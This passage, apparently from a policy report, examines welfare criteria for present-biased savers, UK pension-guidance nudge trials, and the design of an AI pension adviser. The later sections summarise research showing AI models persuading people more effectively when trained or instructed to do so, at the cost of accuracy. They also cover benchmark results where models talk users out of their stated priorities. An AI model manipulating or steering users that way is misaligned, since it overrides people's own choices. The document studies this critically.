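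They describe each choice situation as a pair, (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of available options and *d* is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples of ancillary conditions are the order of a list, the default, and the date of the decision. In the £100 example, *X* is the same both times, but *d* changes from "choosing on date 0" to "choosing on date 1".

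It is sometimes unclear whether a feature belongs to the options or to the act of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner makes the decision for the person. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The moment at which the person chooses has no meaning if the planner chooses, so it belongs in *d*.

The analyst then selects the welfare-relevant domain, which is the collection of choice situations that will count as evidence about the person's good. It can include every situation or leave some out. Within that domain, Bernheim and Rangel define a relation called P*:

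*x* P* *y* if the person never chooses *y* in any situation in the domain where both *x* and *y* are available.

The person need not always choose *x*, since they may sometimes prefer a third option. P* has no cycles, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option ranks above. P* also never overrules a choice within the domain, because if the person picks an option from some set, nothing else in that set ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation that never overrules such a choice ranks more pairs of options.

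If the domain includes both dates, P* does not rank £100 against £120, because the person chooses each once. £120 ranks higher if the analyst excludes the choice on date 1, and £100 ranks higher if the analyst excludes the choice on date 0. If the later payment were £150 instead of £120, the person would wait on either date (0.7 × 150 = 105, which is more than 100), so P* would rank waiting higher with both choices included.

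P* is much less useful over long periods. When people make decisions in steps, a present-biased person has many chances to give in, and the full domain includes every possible sequence of steps. Suppose β is 0.95 and each period lasts a day. Under Bernheim and Rangel's formula, P* ranks a payment 30 days away above a payment today only if the later payment is more than four and a half times as large. They accept that the relation may then be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement, so it may be of little help to a pension adviser.

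### Who may exclude a choice

Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for excluding each date. One could exclude the later date because the person then faces immediate temptation, which seems to cause lapses of self-control. But one could instead exclude date 0, because people may think about a reward too abstractly from a distance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices cannot settle which argument is right.

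Asking people which of their choices should count is not an impartial way to decide whether choices made in advance deserve more weight. They would have to answer on date 0 or earlier, so their answer would itself be a choice made in advance. For example, a saver might tell the adviser in January to make them wait in March. The adviser may have good reason to honour that instruction, as people honour agreements, but it does not prove that the saver was wiser in January.

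Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The person might have missed an option, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly forecast a consequence. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors do not want to be hit by a car and would choose differently if they noticed the traffic.

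By this test, the saver's request counts for little while they expect to receive £60,000. Once they learn that they would receive £46,054 and ask again, the test gives no reason to ignore them, because impatience is not a false belief. Bernheim and Rangel also allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. A designer could try to show that the prospect of cash affects savers similarly, but would need evidence that their forecasts are faulty, not just that they are hasty.

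Excluding a well-informed choice because it is impatient is therefore a value judgement. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) supports AI "choice engines" that would help consumers who lack information or have biases that harm their future selves. But someone who counts the £20 lost on date 1 as such a harm has already favoured the person's preferences on date 0. Sunstein also wants consumers to keep a high degree of freedom, since they care about different things, and that freedom limits the harm when a choice engine favours the wrong preferences.

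### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein wrote that their proposals should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". This criterion rules out intervening only because an official dislikes how savers spend their money, but it does not settle which judgement counts when a person makes one judgement and later the opposite one.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, separates three kinds of case. Some people already have clear preferences and need help acting on them, like a saver who wants to stagger withdrawals but cannot find the form. Others have a self-control problem that a nudge can help them overcome. The hardest cases involve people who would be content with whatever a nudge led them to, or whose preferences the nudge helped to form. For these, Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding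 out what informed people select when they have to choose actively.

The £100 example seems to belong with the self-control cases only if the person agrees, for instance by regretting taking the money and asking for help next time. Someone who takes the £100 every time and is glad to have it may just like having money sooner, even though they once planned otherwise.

In a reply, Sugden (2017) argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their criterion that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". He thought *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. One disputed case is Thomas, a patient who is deciding whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden's objection that any nudge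 that changes Thomas's decision would make him better off as judged by himself. The doctor therefore could not use the criterion to decide which way to nudge him.

Thaler and Sunstein's fuller account refers to informed preferences, meaning what people would choose under better conditions. They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The person choosing between £100 and £120 knows both amounts and both dates, so more information or cognitive ability would not change the choice. Only the condition of complete self-control changes it, and applying that condition assumes that wanting the £100 is a failure of control, which is the point in dispute.

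The saver's considered preference is a narrower test. It works well when the saver is mistaken about tax, but it does not settle whether the adviser should trust the saver's reflection in January or in March. Sugden judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people and does not try to rank the £100 against the £120. An adviser that followed this view would make sure the saver knew about both options and could still choose either.

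### Learning from people who choose consistently

Some people choose the same option however it is presented. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, treat these people's choices as evidence of what they prefer. The paper's method can estimate how many such people there are even when researchers see each person choose only once.

Suppose an internet company asks to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. When they have to opt out, 65% allow it and 35% refuse. Goldin and Reck assume that the two groups of customers are alike and that no one rejects an option because it is the default. The 40% who agreed had to act against the default, so 40% of customers would agree under either policy. By the same reasoning, 35% would refuse under either. So 75% of customers choose consistently, and about 53% of them (40 out of 75) prefer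 to share their data.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees joined. Afterwards, 85.9% did and 14.1% opted out. Adding the 49.1% who opted in to the 14.1% who opted out gives 63.2% who would have made the same choice under either system. Of those, 77.7% preferred to join.

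The remaining 36.8% went with whatever default the firm set. An estimate for the whole workforce depends on what one assumes about this group.

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They are no keener to join than consistent employees | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 75.0% |
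| They followed it because they had less to gain from choosing for themselves | 69.2% |

These figures are fairly good grounds for an employer to enroll people automatically, but they are much weaker evidence about any one employee. For instance, people likely to leave within two years were less inclined to join, with good reason, because the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years.

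The method also depends on people who choose consistently choosing well. If everyone in a study is present-biased and the researchers vary only the default, some people will choose the smaller, earlier payment whatever the default, and the researchers will count this as their preference. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that traditional analysis of choices has the same weakness.

Researchers can avoid this by also varying the date of the choice, but then they have to decide what the people who switch prefer. On the long-term view, which ignores β, everyone who switches as in the £100 example prefers to wait. On the short-term view, which keeps β, none of them do. If 60% of consistent choosers prefer to wait, it would be wrong on either view to assume that 60% of these switchers do too. Researchers cannot use the consistent choosers to decide which date should count for someone like the saver.

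### The dispute over preference purification

Infante and colleagues develop Sugden's doubt that each person has a consistent, rational agent inside them. They argue that preference purification, the attempt to recover true preferences by removing mistakes, depends on such an agent. The method uses psychology to explain people's errors but not how the agent reaches its own rational choices.

They illustrate the objection with Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. But these facts may not determine which is better overall, and if they don't, SuperReasoner can, like Joe, choose whichever item is at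 the front without making an error. In that case, correcting all of Joe's mistakes would not reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

If a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one. Infante and colleagues point out that an invented ranking is not a hidden preference Joe already had.

Infante and colleagues include Bernheim and Rangel in this criticism, since excluding choices that people made with impaired reasoning is also a way of purifying the evidence. The criticism is weaker here because Bernheim defines welfare directly by choice and makes no claim about underlying objectives. If the remaining choices conflict, P* leaves the options unranked, as it would with Joe's cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues find this result rather unhelpful, but it does not require an inner agent.

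They also accept that some mistakes are clear. Energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to find the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume these customers would rather pay less. The closest pension case is a saver choosing between two providers that charge different fees but would pay out the same amount on the same day. An adviser can safely call choosing the more expensive one a mistake, but it cannot be as confident when one option pays more and the other pays sooner.

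The philosopher Daniel Hausman had supported purifying preferences to measure welfare, but had doubts about nudging people. Infante and colleagues had presented him as endorsing the approach they criticised, and acknowledged in their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), that he did not fully endorse it. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification does not need an inner agent if rationality means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than that they result from a particular process of reasoning. An economist would then look for a consistent set of preferences that fits the person, without claiming that some part of the person had already worked it out.

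Beck's argument makes purification more plausible as psychology, but in practice more than one consistent set of preferences may fit a person's choices. In the example, "always wait for the extra £20" and "always take the money when it comes" are both consistent, and each matches one of the two choices.

Another option is to keep true preferences as the standard but allow them to depend on context. A person may reasonably want different food when hungry, or want cash sooner after a frightening diagnosis. An adviser would then have to find out which changes in circumstance matter to the user, as the diagnosis does, and which are incidental to how the options are presented, as the position of the cake probably is.

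### What an AI adviser can infer from a conversation

Unlike an economist who has only a record of past choices, an AI adviser can ask follow-up questions. The table shows how each criterion would apply to the whole-pot request.

| Criterion | What the adviser needs to find out | What it could wrongly infer | When it should leave the choice to the saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| P* | Whether the saver would choose the same at another time or with the facts in another order | That an impatient choice must be a confused one | When well-informed answers still conflict |
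| As judged by themselves | Whether the saver sees their haste as a problem and wants help with it | That a saver who is content later must have received good advice | When the saver does not see a problem |
| Informed preference | Whether the saver knows that £46,054 would arrive, and what the money is for | That everyone who knows the tax bill would wait | When the saver understands the bill and asks again |
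| Consistent choosers | What similar savers choose under every presentation | That this saver wants what most of them want | When the saver has reasons that the data do not cover |
| Sugden's opportunities | Whether the saver knows about every option and can use it | That a saver who never mentions an option has rejected it | As soon as the options are known and open |

AI systems can learn something about people's preferences from limited evidence. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) analysed how 267 US adults chose between pairs of lotteries. Each participant made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the participant's choices, and another was given only the instructions. Both then predicted 13 new choices.

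The copy that saw past choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy that saw instructions. An AI with no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, so knowing the person improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Prediction was difficult partly because people left useful information out of their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from the participant's own choices, accuracy rose to 73%.

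People who chose inconsistently were harder for the AIs to predict. Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals per person, in which someone's preference between two lotteries switched after a change that standard theory treats as irrelevant. For each reversal, accuracy was 2.6 points lower for the AI that saw choices and 4.1 points lower for the one that saw instructions. An adviser that relies on what savers write may therefore do worst with people whose wishes are least settled. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one copy did better than the other, 56% of participants picked the better one, which was not reliably more than chance.

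Ellis and Huang also gave AI models both kinds of evidence and looked at cases where the two pointed to different choices. Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A public body that switches models could therefore change which of a user's preferences count without intending to.

Even if an AI could predict perfectly that the person in the £100 example will wait if they choose on date 0 and take the £100 if they choose on date 1, it would still need a reason to act on one choice rather than the other. Ellis and Huang leave present bias to future research, noting that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

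Inferring motives is riskier than predicting choices, because the same behaviour can have several explanations. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone juggling administrative tasks. That person may tend to overcommit, if they have also been volunteering for extra work, or may be procrastinating, if they have important projects unfinished. Similarly, a saver who asks three times how soon the money will arrive could be impatient or could be facing eviction. The adviser should ask why the saver is in a hurry before treating the haste as a bias.

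But Kanwal and Tran argue that asking about a preference is itself an intervention, since people often form preferences in response to the wording and the comparisons in front of them. A saver might say no both to "Would you still want all of it now if the tax came to £13,946?", which emphasises the tax, and to "Do you want to wait until April for half of your money?", which emphasises the delay.

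The adviser can use this to test how settled the saver's wishes are. It could ask about the tax first and about the delay later in the conversation. If the saver gives the same answer both times, the adviser has reasonable evidence of what they want and can act on it. The test is imperfect. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see two presentations can affect their choices, and a present-biased saver might ask for the cash under both wordings. The test also takes time, so it suits decisions that are hard to reverse.

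If the saver's answers conflict, the adviser can point this out and ask, "You said you didn't want to pay the extra £4,054, but you also said you didn't want to wait for half the money. Which matters more to you?" It should not pick the answer it likes better. Whether the saver already knows or decides only when asked, they will have compared the two considerations directly, and the adviser has no better evidence for overriding their choice.

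Asking savers later whether they are happy is a weaker check than it appears. Like Thomas, they may approve of the advice whether it persuaded them to value caution or encouraged them to enjoy their money. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that satisfying preferences becomes a fragile standard when an AI system shapes the preferences it observes. It proposes also looking at whether people understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims.

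Some users cannot settle a conflict in this way. Bernheim and Rangel accept that for people with severe dementia, most or all choices may be unreliable evidence. They suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose reasoning is intact. A chatbot cannot safely diagnose dementia from typed messages or construct such a substitute, so it should pass the conversation to a person if it sees signs of serious confusion. Preferring the money in March despite understanding the tax is not such a sign.

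## Nudges, defaults and framing in conversation

An adviser that leaves the choice to the saver must still decide how to end its reply. It could ask "Shall I draft the request for the full £60,000?" or "Shall I book you a free appointment first?" Both questions leave every option open and can be answered in one word, but each makes one next step easier than the others.

### Nudges and their neighbours

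Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. This definition covers even a plain statement of the tax bill, if it reliably leads people to wait. In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued for limiting the word to influences that make use of flaws in how people decide, such as inertia. On their account, facts and arguments are not nudges because they work through a person's judgement.

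Hausman and Welch also distinguished between two things an adviser can damage, a person's range of options and the person's control over their own deliberation. Coercion removes options or attaches penalties to them. A nudge leaves the options alone but can weaken the person's control, so they did not think a nudge was acceptable just because it was gentle.

In the whole-pot request, telling the saver "the tax would be £13,946" is information. Saying "You want to clear £14,000 of debt, and the tax-free part would cover that" is persuasion, because it gives the saver a reason they can check and reject. Pre-filling the withdrawal form with £27,000, which the saver can change, is a nudge. Inventing a deadline to frighten the saver into waiting is manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness. Threatening to stop the saver's universal credit unless they wait is coercion.

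Philosophers disagree about when a nudge becomes manipulation, and the same sentence can be either. "Most people in your position spread their withdrawals" is information if it is true and the saver wants to know. It is a nudge if the designer included it because people tend to follow a crowd, and manipulation if nobody has checked whether most people do this.

### Nudging towards help or towards an option

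A designer needs a view about how much this saver should withdraw in order to pre-fill £27,000. Offering an appointment requires only the view that people decide better after hearing their options explained, and the saver can still withdraw everything after attending.

A nudge can strongly affect what people choose. In the Association of British Insurers' trial, more people chose the suggested amount when a button selected it for them, although they had no new reason to choose it.

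Nudging towards help is less intrusive, but guidance still leads many people to change their plans, and an appointment takes time that a saver with an eviction notice may not have.

### The Stronger Nudge trial

The Money and Pensions Service commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a British government unit, to test ways of getting more savers to use Pension Wise. *The Stronger Nudge* (Farghly, Milward and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that ran for 19 weeks from October 2019 at Aviva, Hargreaves Lansdown and Legal & General. The trial covered customers over 50 who rang to take money from a pension or ask how to do so.

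The researchers randomised the call handlers rather than the customers. One group of handlers carried on as before, which usually meant mentioning Pension Wise and giving its contact details. A second group offered to book an appointment during the call, and a third offered to transfer the customer to Pension Wise's own booking staff. Both new scripts described the appointment as free, impartial and "the next step in the process", and mentioned good feedback from earlier customers.

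The analysis left out the 27% of callers who said they had received guidance or advice in the past year. Among the remaining 4,135 callers, 3.1% of the control group booked an appointment within six weeks, compared with 13.5% of those offered a booking and 14.1% of those offered a transfer. Farghly and colleagues worried that people might agree out of politeness and not turn up, so they also counted attendance. About 11% of each nudged group attended, compared with just under 3% of the control group.

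Some customers may have booked out of politeness. Those offered a transfer kept 76.7% of the appointments they booked, compared with 89.5% in the control group. But this drop was small compared with the rise in bookings.

The nudge worked much better for some callers than for others. About two-thirds had rung to ask for a specific way of taking their money, and the rest were exploring their options. In the researchers' regression, the odds of booking were more than four times as high for those exploring. Interviews fitted this pattern. People who felt they knew a great deal about pensions tended to decline, as did people who felt they knew very little and simply wanted a lump sum. One recalled, "I had one aim to get the money, that was it". The saver in the whole-pot request sounds like that caller, so the trial's average probably overstates the effect the same offer would have on that saver.

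### Packs and letters

Earlier trials used printed material. Pension companies sent customers nearing retirement a "wake-up pack", which could run to more than 100 pages and had to include a letter about Pension Wise. Glazebrook, Larkin and Costa (2017), in *Improving engagement with pension decisions*, report three attempts to make people notice it. They printed a different web address in each version of the pack and counted the visits to each.

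Royal London put the letter at the front of the pack and personalised it, and website visits fell for reasons the researchers could not explain. Standard Life printed it on orange paper. The researchers concluded that the colour worked, although the difference was small and not statistically significant. LV= replaced the whole pack with a "Pension Passport", a single sheet with the essential facts and a clear next step. This raised visits about tenfold and calls to Pension Wise from 5.2% to 8.7%. All the website figures are probably too low because they exclude people who used a search engine.

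A later project, *Smarter Signposting* (Eno-Amooquaye, Hardy and colleagues, 2021), chose its audience more carefully, using Royal London's records to find customers who were heading for a low retirement income and saving little. In the winter of 2020–21, it sent 87,309 of them a letter or email pointing to free guidance. One version stressed the company's duty of care, one stressed that the message was meant for the recipient, and one urged people to act now. Only 240 people rang, and the three versions did equally badly. Every customer received some message, so the trial can't show how many would have rung without one.

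| Trial | Change | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal London packs, 2015 | Personalised, with the letter at the front | Visited website | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Standard Life packs, 2015 | Letter on orange paper | Visited website | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| LV= packs, 2015–16 | One page instead of a pack | Visited website | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| Stronger Nudge calls, 2019–20 | Offer to book during the call | Attended appointment | Under 3% | About 11% |
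| Royal London messages, 2020–21 | Three behavioural messages | Rang for guidance | Not measured | 0.27% |

The FCA's own trials with two firms were similarly discouraging. According to a summary in the Financial Capability Strategy's *Testing retirement communications*, a notice on the front page and a one-page insert had no significant effect on most outcomes. Reminder letters got people to contact their provider sooner but did not increase the number who did so over the whole trial.

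The two interventions that worked reduced what the customer had to do. The Pension Passport cut the reading to one page, and the call handlers offered to make the booking while the customer was already on the phone. Most of the interventions that failed tried to make people notice or care. An AI adviser's position is more like the call handler's, because the user has come with a question and the adviser could make the booking in the same conversation.

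### From trial to rule

The FCA's *The stronger nudge to pensions guidance* (2021) requires pension companies, from 1 June 2022, to refer customers to Pension Wise once they have decided in principle how to take their money. The company must explain what Pension Wise is for, offer to book an appointment and record any refusal. The Department for Work and Pensions made similar regulations for workplace schemes run by trustees. Under both sets of rules, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *FCA and DWP publish final rules for stronger nudge to pensions guidance*, a customer's request generally cannot go ahead until they have either had guidance or opted out.

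About half of the respondents to the FCA's consultation thought the nudge came too late, after people had made up their minds. The trial gives this view some support, since the explorers were the most eager to book. The FCA replied that it could not require an earlier nudge because the legislation tied it to an application for the money.

The results have been modest. In *Pension Wise*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Emma Reynolds (2024) reported about 124,000 attended appointments in the first year of the rules and 119,000 in the second, 14% and 9% above the level before the rules. The nudge accounted for about 16% of appointments attended, or just under 20,000 a year.

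The trial results would have suggested more appointments. Jones (2025), in *Fewer pension savers using regulated advice before accessing pots*, reports FCA figures showing that people accessed 962,000 pension pots in 2024–25, 31% of them after regulated advice. If the nudge had brought an extra 8% of the remaining 660,000 or so to an appointment, as in the trial, that would have meant about 53,000 more appointments a year. Many people own several pots, so the true comparison is less stark, but only 11% of the pots accessed that year were accessed after using Pension Wise.

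One likely reason is a shortage of appointments. Quilter's *Disappointing impact of stronger nudge highlights need for earlier pensions engagement* reports waits of more than a month. Quilter has a commercial interest because it sells financial advice, but a long wait would plausibly put off people who have already decided to take their money. Call handlers may also read out a compulsory offer with less conviction than one they were trained to deliver for a trial. Either way, a public AI adviser that nudges people towards human help needs enough staff to provide it.

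### Why nobody tested automatic appointments

Some MPs wanted to go further and make guidance the default. The pension company would book each customer an appointment, and anyone who did not want it could cancel. Parliament had already voted against one version of this. According to the FCA's earlier consultation paper, that version would have offered people a pre-booked appointment five years before they could draw their pension.

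*MPs urge government to trial automatic Pension Wise appointments*, by Bahr, reports that the Work and Pensions Committee's *Protecting pension savers* (2022) called for two trials of automatic appointments, one of them with an appointment when a person first takes money out of their pension. The committee also wanted a target of at least 60% of people using Pension Wise or paid-for advice before taking money out.

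The government refused both the trials and the target. The pensions minister, Guy Opperman (2022), had argued in a letter to the committee that many people of 50 have no plans to touch their pension for another 15 or 20 years, and that Pension Wise helps most when someone is weighing their options. Automatic appointments would also need new primary legislation. Opperman gave what he called very basic estimates that booking one for every workplace saver who turned 50 would cost £45 million to £80 million a year. In its formal response, reported in Pensions Age's *Govt rejects WPC's call for automatic Pension Wise appointments*, the government added that an appointment at the wrong time might encourage people to take their savings too early.

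These are reasonable doubts about a national policy, but weaker reasons not to run a trial. A trial could test whether appointments at 50 prompt early withdrawals. The committee's chair, Stephen Timms, had asked why a trial would need legislation when the Stronger Nudge trial had not. Opperman answered that existing powers could not support a system of automatic appointments. That does not explain why willing pension companies could not have tested one. According to Pensions Expert, Timms warned afterwards that use of Pension Wise would stay low without an ambitious target.

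Ministers have kept to this position on universal pension advice, a more expensive idea. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it would cost around £2 billion and require the advice sector to double in size (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister pointed instead to Pension Wise, the stronger nudge and targeted support. Automatic conversations with an AI adviser would cost far less than automatic appointments, but they would not remove the worry about timing.

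### How large nudge effects are

The gap between the Stronger Nudge trial and what followed it fits a wider pattern. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two US nudge units, including some that no journal had published. The academic trials raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from 26%. The nudge units' trials raised it by an average of 1.4 points, from about 17%.

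DellaVigna and Linos attributed much of the difference to publication bias. Suppose 20 small teams test a nudge with a true effect of one point. By chance, some will measure an effect of eight points and others none. If journals publish mainly the large effects, a reader who averages the published results will think the nudge works much better than it does.

Researchers have also disputed how much publication bias affects the nudging literature as a whole. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people doing something from 20% to about 35%. They found signs of publication bias but thought their conclusion still held. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*,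 using a method that averages over several models of how journals select results. Their corrected estimate was 0.04, which would raise the share from 20% to about 21% and was compatible with no effect.

Neither average is much use to a designer because, as Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues argued in a separate letter, the studies cover interventions too varied for anyone to expect a consistent effect. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive, rather than negative, for changes to the structure of a decision, such as defaults. Automatic enrolment at the American firm that Goldin and Reck studied raised pension membership by far more than publication bias could explain. A designer should expect a good deal from changing a default but little from rewording a message, and should test both.

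### What changes in a conversation

Nearly all of this evidence concerns nudges that are the same for everyone, but an AI adviser can fit its wording to what a particular user has said. If a saver mentions a grandchild, the adviser can describe the £4,946 as money for the grandchild. If the saver sounds anxious, it can emphasise the risk of running out of money.

Two experiments on political persuasion disagree about how much personalisation matters. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates where the two differed. Without those facts it had no reliable advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025),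 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on about 77,000 people and found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to, had a far larger effect, but also made its claims less accurate.

The second experiment is much larger and deserves more weight. It also found that a conversation changed people's views 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same kind of model. Findings about political opinions may not apply to pension plans, but its results suggest that a public body should worry more about the goal it gives its adviser than about what the adviser knows about the saver.

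A conversation also gives the adviser several attempts to persuade. If each warning changed the minds of 5% of the savers still determined to withdraw everything, five warnings would sway about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). The attempts would not really be independent, since savers get used to a warning or irritated by it. But if the tax doesn't sway a saver, the adviser can move on to universal credit, and then to life at 80. Each point may be true and relevant, yet the sequence can wear someone down.

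Defaults are also harder to spot in a chat. On a form, the default is a visible ticked box, but in a conversation it is often the offer at the end of a reply. A saver can accept "Shall I set up £27,000?" with a yes, but has to work out and type any other amount.

Nudges by an AI adviser are difficult to inspect. A regulator can read the Stronger Nudge script in a minute, although nearly all the call handlers adapted it to their own style. A model words its advice differently each time, so publishing its instructions shows what the designers intended but not what users were told. An auditor therefore has to compare replies across thousands of conversations.

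### What HumanAgencyBench measures

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is an automated test of this kind. It covers six behaviours that the researchers think help people shape their own futures, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users and graded them. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped them by meaning and took one from each group to get 500 varied tests. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies of 25 models, starting each reply at ten points and deducting points for listed faults.

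In the test of important decisions, the user asks the model to make a major life choice, promises to act on the answer and gives a reason for handing over the decision, such as stress. Average scores were 59.5% for Anthropic's models, 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Scores also differed as widely within one company, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 at 3.5%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then gave a recommendation.

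A low score here does not prove bad steering, because the imaginary user has asked for a decision and an adviser that gives one is following instructions. If a saver writes "I'm exhausted, just tell me which and I'll do it", a neutral adviser would score well and a user-directed one badly. The benchmark's scoring is based on the view that people should not hand consequential choices to a chatbot after a single message. That view is defensible, but it is also disputed in the debate over how advisers should behave.

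The "value manipulation" test comes closer to measuring unwanted steering. The user states an unusual priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional benefit, such as more money. The model loses marks for pushing the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models, which were the best at leaving decisions to users, did worst on this test, scoring 25.1%, while Meta's scored 56.2%. A model can therefore leave decisions to users and still talk them out of what they care about. GOV.UK Chat's published record names an Anthropic model, so its team would benefit from testing for both behaviours.

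The scoring method is more useful than the scores themselves, because the companies have since replaced the models tested. Each test is also a single exchange, whereas most failures in the caregiver study came after the first reply. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn against using the scores to rank models. The marking does seem consistent. On important decisions, ratings by o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed almost perfectly. Across all six behaviours, o3's ratings agreed with the average human rating better than individual human raters' did.

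### Four tests for an acceptable nudge

A public adviser needs some way to decide which nudges to use. Four tests recur in the literature: whether the service could defend the nudge in public, whether people can easily refuse it, whether they would endorse it, and whether good evidence shows that it helps. Two possible nudges for the whole-pot request illustrate these tests. One is to offer to book a Pension Wise appointment before explaining how to withdraw the money. The other is to fill in the withdrawal form with £27,000.

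Thaler and Sunstein take the publicity test from Rawls, which says that a government should not adopt a policy it could not defend openly to its citizens. The appointment passes easily, since the FCA's published rules require much the same thing. The £27,000 passes only if the adviser explains where the figure comes from, for instance by writing, "I've put in the most you can take this year without paying 40% tax. Change it to whatever you need."

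Explaining a default does not stop it from working. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a form about end-of-life care had a pre-selected answer, and the default still influenced what they chose. This helps defenders of nudging, because it means nudges need not be hidden. But it also means that disclosing a default protects people less than one might hope.

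A nudge is easy to refuse if refusing takes a single reply, needs no reason and settles the matter. When a user says "No thanks, just tell me how", the adviser should give the instructions straight away and not renew the offer two messages later. Changing the £27,000 looks just as easy, but a saver who can't work out a better figure will probably leave it alone, so a nudge can be hard to refuse for the people it affects most.

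Like any standard based on people's own judgements, the endorsement test is hard to apply when those judgements conflict. In a conversation, the adviser can partly avoid this problem by comparing the nudge with a goal the saver has already stated. The saver who wants to clear the card debt could do so with the tax-free quarter, whereas withdrawing £27,000 would cost £4,050 in tax. The pre-filled form would lead this saver away from that goal, but the appointment would not. Some callers in the Stronger Nudge trial, however, resented even the offer of an appointment as one more obstacle to getting their money.

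Designers are more likely to wrongly believe they have passed the evidence test than any other. The Stronger Nudge trial shows that the offer gets people to appointments, but it did not measure whether they then paid less tax or were happier with what they did. The evidence for the £27,000 is no better, because the insurers' trial tested only an amount that the researchers had made sure was right.

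The appointment is therefore the better nudge, as long as the saver can get one soon and can decline it once. The form would work better if it left the amount blank and asked above it, "How much do you need, and by when?"

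## Requests that carry serious risk

Asking "How much do you need, and by when?" works well for most withdrawals. It fails if a stranger on the phone is dictating the saver's answers, or if the saver is too confused to follow the question. An adviser needs stronger responses for these cases and a rule for when to use them.

### A ladder of six responses

| Response | In the whole-pot request | Cost to a saver with good reasons |
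|---|---|---|
| Answer | Explains how to ask the pension company for the money | None |
| Answer with a warning | Adds the £13,946 tax bill | A few seconds' reading |
| Ask about reasons | Asks what the money is for and who suggested withdrawing it | Some privacy |
| Suggest a delay | Proposes waiting a week before sending the form | A week, if the saver agrees |
| Hand over to a person | Books a call with a specialist | The wait, and explaining everything again |
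| Refuse | Declines to help with a full withdrawal | The adviser's help |

The order is only approximate, since speaking to a specialist who is free now is less of a burden on the saver than waiting a week. An adviser should also be able to return to a milder step. If it asks why the saver wants the money and learns that it is to pay off a card debt at 30% interest, it can go back to helping with the form.

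A neutral adviser will mostly answer, warn and hand over. A paternalistic adviser intervenes more strongly whenever it thinks the user is about to make a bad choice. A user-directed adviser has reason to do so only when it doubts that the request is really the user's own or that fulfilling it will achieve what the user wants.

### What should move an adviser up the ladder

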